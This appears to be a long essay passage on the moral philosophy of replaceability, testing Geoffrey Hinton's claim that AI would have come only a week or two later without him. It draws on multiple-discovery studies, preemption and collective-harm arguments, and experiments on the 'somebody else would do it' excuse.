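The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he reported on 264 cases that he and Elinor Barber had examined. Two people or groups made the same discovery in 179 cases, and three or more did in the rest. He argued that many discoveries with only one discoverer would have had more if rivals had not stopped work when they saw the result in print.

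Merton thought great scientists still make a difference. He saw a genius as someone whose discoveries would eventually have been made without them, but only by many other scientists. His example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who made at least 32 discoveries that were also made by others, 30 scientists in total. Hinton fits this pattern well. Werbos, Rumelhart and LeCun could have replaced him on backpropagation, Bengio perhaps on training deep networks, and Cireşan's group on images. That is a lot of people for a field that, by Hinton's own estimate, once had about a hundred.

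Merton's list includes only discoveries that people made more than once, so we can't use it to estimate how many discoveries would never have had a second discoverer. Hinton's habits may also have made him unusually likely to duplicate other people's work. His supervisor taught him to solve a problem before reading about it, and he abandoned what would have been his first paper when he found the result in a textbook.

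Economists have a more direct test, seeing what happens when a leading scientist dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent American life scientists who had died while still active, and compared the small research areas around their work with similar areas whose leaders had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the area, but people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were more likely than usual to become highly cited.

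This partly supports Hinton's claim, since the areas did not collapse without their leaders. But they moved in new directions, so this is stronger evidence that somebody would have done something than that they would have done the same work. In an earlier study of 112 such deaths, *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang also found that co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

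Hinton's case differs from these in important ways. The scientists who died had already made their discoveries and trained many of their students, whereas his excuse depends on what the field would have been like without him from the start. They also led successful areas of biology, and part of the paper's explanation is that outsiders are discouraged from entering a field while its star is alive. Hinton was closer to an outsider for most of his career. The results are also averages over hundreds of people, so a few of those deaths could have made an enormous difference and most very little.

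A delay of a week or two is realistic in some kinds of science. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Scooped!* (2025) studies races between teams of biologists working out the structure of the same protein. In such a race everybody knows the problem and roughly how to solve it, so if one team drops out, another will soon finish. Before 2012, by contrast, most researchers did not think neural networks were worth working on.

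### How long a delay?

The total delay from Hinton's absence wouldn't simply be the sum of the delays to each of his contributions. If somebody else had popularised backpropagation in 1989 instead of 1986, researchers in 2012 would still have had the same chips and the same photographs. A later start would also have come with faster chips, so the field could have made up some of the lost time. But with fewer students and successes to point to, the remaining believers might have found it harder to get jobs and keep going.

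Nobody can calculate how much later the work would have come without Hinton, but a delay of one to five years seems a better guess than a week or two. The ImageNet result alone could easily have come a year later. A delay of decades is hard to believe, because Cireşan's group was already winning contests and LeCun knew what to try next.

Without Hinton, AI would probably have turned out much the same, since other people had the algorithm and he supplied neither the chips nor the data. Companies also wanted the technology, and Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid against Google for the company he and his students had set up. But different people might have ended up in charge of AI, and nobody knows whether they would have been more careful.

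### Credit and blame

If being replaceable lowers Hinton's share of the blame for AI, it should lower his share of the credit as well. He largely accepts this, so it would be unfair to accuse him of taking all the credit while sharing out only the blame. He wrote in 2020 that backpropagation was a rare case in which an academic feels he has had "too much credit". On the day he won the Nobel Prize, he called it recognition for a large community and said that his students were "much cleverer than me", according to the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024).

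But scientists give people credit even for work that others could have done. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited Linnainmaa and Werbos in the document explaining Hinton's prize, and wrote that he and his co-authors had "reinvented" the two men's method. It still honoured him for his work. Hill and Stein found that a team that lost a race to publish a structure still received about 45% of the citations. If people deserve blame on the same basis as credit, being replaceable doesn't reduce Hinton's blame either.

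He could answer that a prize rewards skill and persistence, which are admirable even in someone who makes no difference to the outcome, whereas blame for a bad outcome depends on making a difference. He could then accept the prize without giving up the excuse. But his persistence is also the best evidence against his estimate of a week or two. He advised researchers that day to stick with an idea for as long as they could see nothing wrong with it. He had done so himself for decades, when most people in AI were telling him to stop.

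## If somebody else would have done it, is that an excuse?

Suppose Hinton is right, and without him AI would have arrived a week or two later in much the same form. He still needs several more steps to conclude that he has little to feel guilty about. In full, the argument is:

1. If Hinton had not done his work, somebody else would have done it at about the same time and with about the same results.
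2. So his work made the world no worse.
3. An act that makes the world no worse is not wrong.
4. Nobody is to blame for an act that is not wrong.
5. So Hinton is not to blame for his work.

The argument moves from a claim about the world ("I made no difference") to one about the act ("it was permissible") and then to one about the person ("I am not to blame"). One of these claims can be true while another is false. Iggy, who unknowingly put poisoned sugar in a friend's coffee, made a terrible difference but is not to blame. A gunman who tries to shoot someone is very much to blame, even if his pistol jams and he makes no difference to anybody.

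### Two assassins

Two assassins are waiting on a roof for the same politician. The first shoots him dead. If she had not fired, the second would have shot him a moment later. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces a result that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. The first assassin can truthfully say that the politician would have died anyway, but she still murdered him. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule.

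Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company Enron's losses, rejected the excuse in his own case. He said that if he had refused to go along, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it." Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, quote him comparing this reasoning to excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it.

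Hinton could object that assassins want their victims dead, whereas he wished nobody any harm. But most people would blame a shopkeeper who sold rat poison to a man who said he would put it in his wife's tea, even if she didn't want the wife to die and the shop next door would have sold him the same tin. If the man had said nothing about his wife, the shopkeeper would have a good defence, whatever the shop next door would have done.

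The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain why backups matter so little in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In one example, Betty sets off explosives in a glacier and starts an avalanche that crushes an enemy fortress. Unknown to her, the glacier was already breaking up, and a natural avalanche would have crushed the fortress at the same moment. Fischer and Ravizza hold Betty responsible even though the outcome was inevitable. To decide whether someone controlled an outcome, they ask whether it would have changed if that person had acted differently, leaving out any backup cause that never came into play. With the natural avalanche left out, the fate of the fortress depended on Betty, just as the politician's life depended on the first assassin once the second is left out.

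Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge as a separate requirement for responsibility, so on their view ignorance could excuse Hinton, but the fact that somebody else would have done the work could not.

### Harm done together

Hinton's rivals LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber were building neural networks at the same time as he was, so his case is closer to that of two assassins who fire together than to one in which a second assassin waits on a roof. Derek Parfit discussed such a case in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, since the man would have died of the other's shot. If harming people always meant making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, neither shooter would have harmed him.

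Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude innocent people, he proposed that the group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Both gunmen belong to this group, but a passer-by who happened to be whistling does not.

If AI leads to disaster, Hinton will probably belong to such a group, along with many other researchers and the companies that paid them. But Parfit's principle doesn't settle what any one of them should have done. Frank Jackson argued in "Group Morality" (1987) that a group can act wrongly even though each member acts rightly, given what the others are going to do. Hundreds of researchers in several countries would have found it much harder to agree to stop than two gunmen would, and a researcher who stopped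 alone might have achieved nothing.

### The case for the excuse

The excuse is most plausible to people who judge acts only by their consequences. Most such theories compare an act with its alternatives. A surgeon who cuts off a leg to save a life has done something with a bad consequence, but the alternative was worse. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* therefore mistakenly claims that the excuse fails even for these people because an act with a bad consequence is wrong whatever others would have done. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2017) more accurately writes that if nobody can prevent an injury, a utilitarian may regard it as an open question who inflicts it. But the utilitarian might still worry that inflicting it would make one person more likely than another to commit further injustices.

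Jonathan Glover took the excuse seriously in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), where one example is a scientist working on chemical weapons. He thought it was sometimes sound, but that people overlook side effects, such as the example they set, and harms too small to notice. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but everybody still goes hungry. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a share of the hunger, however small his part in each villager's loss.

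Glover's reasoning applies to Hinton if his work brought the danger even slightly closer. His case is different if someone else would have done exactly the same work at the same time, because the danger would then be just as close without him.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill applied this sort of reasoning to jobs. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week, and the person who would otherwise have had her job would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill thinks the same arithmetic applies to harm. If an engineer takes a petrochemical job that would otherwise have gone to someone who would have caused as much pollution, she adds nothing to climate change. If she then gives much of her salary to good charities, she helps some people without leaving anyone worse off.

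MacAskill's conclusion is narrower than Hinton's. He ranks careers by the strength of the altruistic reasons for choosing them, and sets aside what people are obliged to do. He also refuses to defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing and guarding a concentration camp, even though killers and guards are replaceable too. He refuses partly because there are strong moral objections to such work that don't depend on its overall results, so he does not think replaceability alone makes a job acceptable.

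His argument also works only if more people want the job than can have it. That wasn't true of neural networks in the 1980s, so an extra researcher then added to the field. By 2015, plenty of people wanted to work on neural networks at Google, so Hinton was much easier to replace. The excuse is therefore most believable for the years when he could no longer say he didn't know the dangers.

### Equal and worse replacements

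In 2002 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, said that if Britain shut down its defence industry, someone else would supply the arms. In 2016 Boris Johnson, the foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would gladly step in with "nothing like the same compunctions". Johnson's argument is much stronger because he described a replacement worse than Britain, while Blair described an equal one.

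Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with far more zeal, so George could slow the research by accepting. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments.

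Williams did not think such commitments always take priority. In another of his cases, Jim can save nineteen people by shooting one who would have died anyway, and Williams thought Jim probably should. MacAskill gives the real example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately kept them less efficient than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

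Hinton doesn't claim that he kept a worse person out, though he could argue it, since another pioneer might never have warned the public about AI. But that can't have been his reason for doing the work in the 1980s, because he wasn't thinking about the danger then. Williams's objection about commitments also doesn't fit Hinton well, because Hinton believed in what he was doing.

If an equal replacement would have done the work, neither refusing nor going ahead achieves anything. MacAskill's engineer has a further reason to take the job, because she will give away money she earns. But if Hinton uses replaceability to set aside the harm, he can't count the good that AI will do in medicine as his further reason, because that good would have come without him too. The pleasure of discovery, which he called "too sweet" in 2015, did depend on his doing the work himself. It is a good reason to do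 harmless research, but a weak one for taking part in something dangerous.

### What a fortnight could cost

Even if Hinton's estimate of a week or two is correct, he may still have made a difference. The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of the real risk.

If each extra year of preparation would cut the risk of human extinction from AI by one percentage point, two more weeks would cut it by about 0.04 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 2,600. With about 8 billion people alive, losing those two weeks would mean about 3 million expected deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the probability that they do). Very probably nobody would die because of the lost two weeks, but there is a small chance that everybody would. If Hinton brought AI forward by a year, the expected deaths rise to 80 million.

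The benefits of having AI sooner could reverse the result. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a fifth of those deaths, having it two weeks earlier would save about 460,000 lives. That is far fewer than 3 million, so on the first assumption Hinton's work still did harm. But if a year of preparation cuts the risk of extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point, losing two weeks of it adds about 300,000 expected deaths, and having AI earlier is better on balance.

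More time also helps only if people use it to prepare. If every stage of AI development had come two weeks later, people might have started worrying two weeks later too, leaving them no more time to prepare.

Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closest to the truth, so nobody can say whether a two-week delay would have been good or bad. But with so many lives at stake, even "a week or two" is too long to ignore. This is a problem for the excuse because the people most inclined to accept it judge acts by their consequences, so they should also care most about such small changes in risk.

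### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, objected to such excuses in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He called the myth of technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" and wrote that it relieves everyone who truly believes in it of responsibility, although people are in fact making the decisions.

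The belief can also help make itself true. If every researcher carries on because they expect the others to, then they all carry on, and each of them turns out to be right. A technology can be impossible for any one researcher to stop even though its development depends entirely on what they all choose.

Weizenbaum's objection doesn't prove the belief false, since a comforting belief may be correct. The objection fits Hinton's current view that nobody can stop AI better than it fits his early career. So few people believed in neural networks then that "somebody else would have done it" can't have been what kept him going.

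### How people use the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think their own choice makes no difference. Falk and colleagues offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to the gassing of a healthy young mouse. Of the 124 who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice to a group. Anyone who agreed received €10, and if even one person agreed, all eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, and every mouse died. Participants learned afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been gassed.

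Falk and colleagues model the choice with a simple rule. Let *c* be how much a person minds the death of the mice, measured in multiples of how much he values the €10. Let *p* be the probability that his choice will decide the matter, which happens only if all seven others refuse. By taking the money he gains 1 for certain and adds an expected moral cost of *p* × *c*, so he takes it if

*p* × *c* ≤ 1

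Someone who decides alone has a *p* of 1 and will kill only if *c* is no more than 1. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that his choice matters will kill even if *c* is 10. As the rule predicts, participants who thought their choice was less likely to matter were more willing to kill. But 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice made no difference still refused the money.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation per person to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation, 58.3% did. When the groups learned the result and chose again, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, but it barely changed among people deciding alone. Seeing others behave badly made participants more willing to do the same, which is much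 what Weizenbaum feared.

The mouse experiment also illustrates Parfit's argument. On average, between four and five people in each group took the money, so nearly all of them could truthfully say that refusing alone would not have saved the mice, even though together they killed them all.

People do not always use the excuse when they can. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reports experiments in which, if one participant passed up a selfish action, another could sometimes take it instead. Participants were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place, but only when no social norm classed the action as immoral. No norm among researchers condemned AI research in the 1980s, so it was closer to the situation in which participants used the excuse.

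*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, published by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman in 2024, describes an experiment in which participants could make trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. In one market any single trader could supply all the demand, so nobody could prevent a trade by holding back, and 83% tried to trade for tiny gains. In two markets where holding back could reduce the number of trades, only 16% and 32% tried to trade for such gains. Yet participants rated trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets. Many of them apparently acted on the excuse that somebody else would have traded, without believing that it made the trade acceptable.

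Just reading the excuse may make people act more selfishly. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,369 Germans to make choices, such as whether to take an €85 flight or a €110 train journey with far lower emissions. For some participants, the choices had real consequences, in money or in donations to a climate charity. Some also read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, people who read such statements made more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing. Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk and Jean Tirole similarly write in their theoretical paper *Narratives, Imperatives and Moral Reasoning* that such stories "need not be true" to provide an excuse, only minimally plausible.

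These experiments can't show whether the excuse is valid, because people might use a good excuse and a bad one equally often. But they give anyone who stands to gain from the excuse a reason to distrust it. Hinton had less to gain than most when he first used it in public, since he had already left Google and wanted only some comfort. His situation also differed from that of the participants, who knew exactly what harm they were choosing and that others faced the same choice.

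People who sincerely believe that somebody else will do a dangerous thing have a good reason to want rules that bind everybody. Hinton draws that conclusion and wants safety rules for every AI company, but not everyone does. In an experiment by Holzmann (2026), making people's consumption replaceable lowered support for a carbon price by five percentage points when the revenue would go into the general state budget, but not under two other uses of the money.
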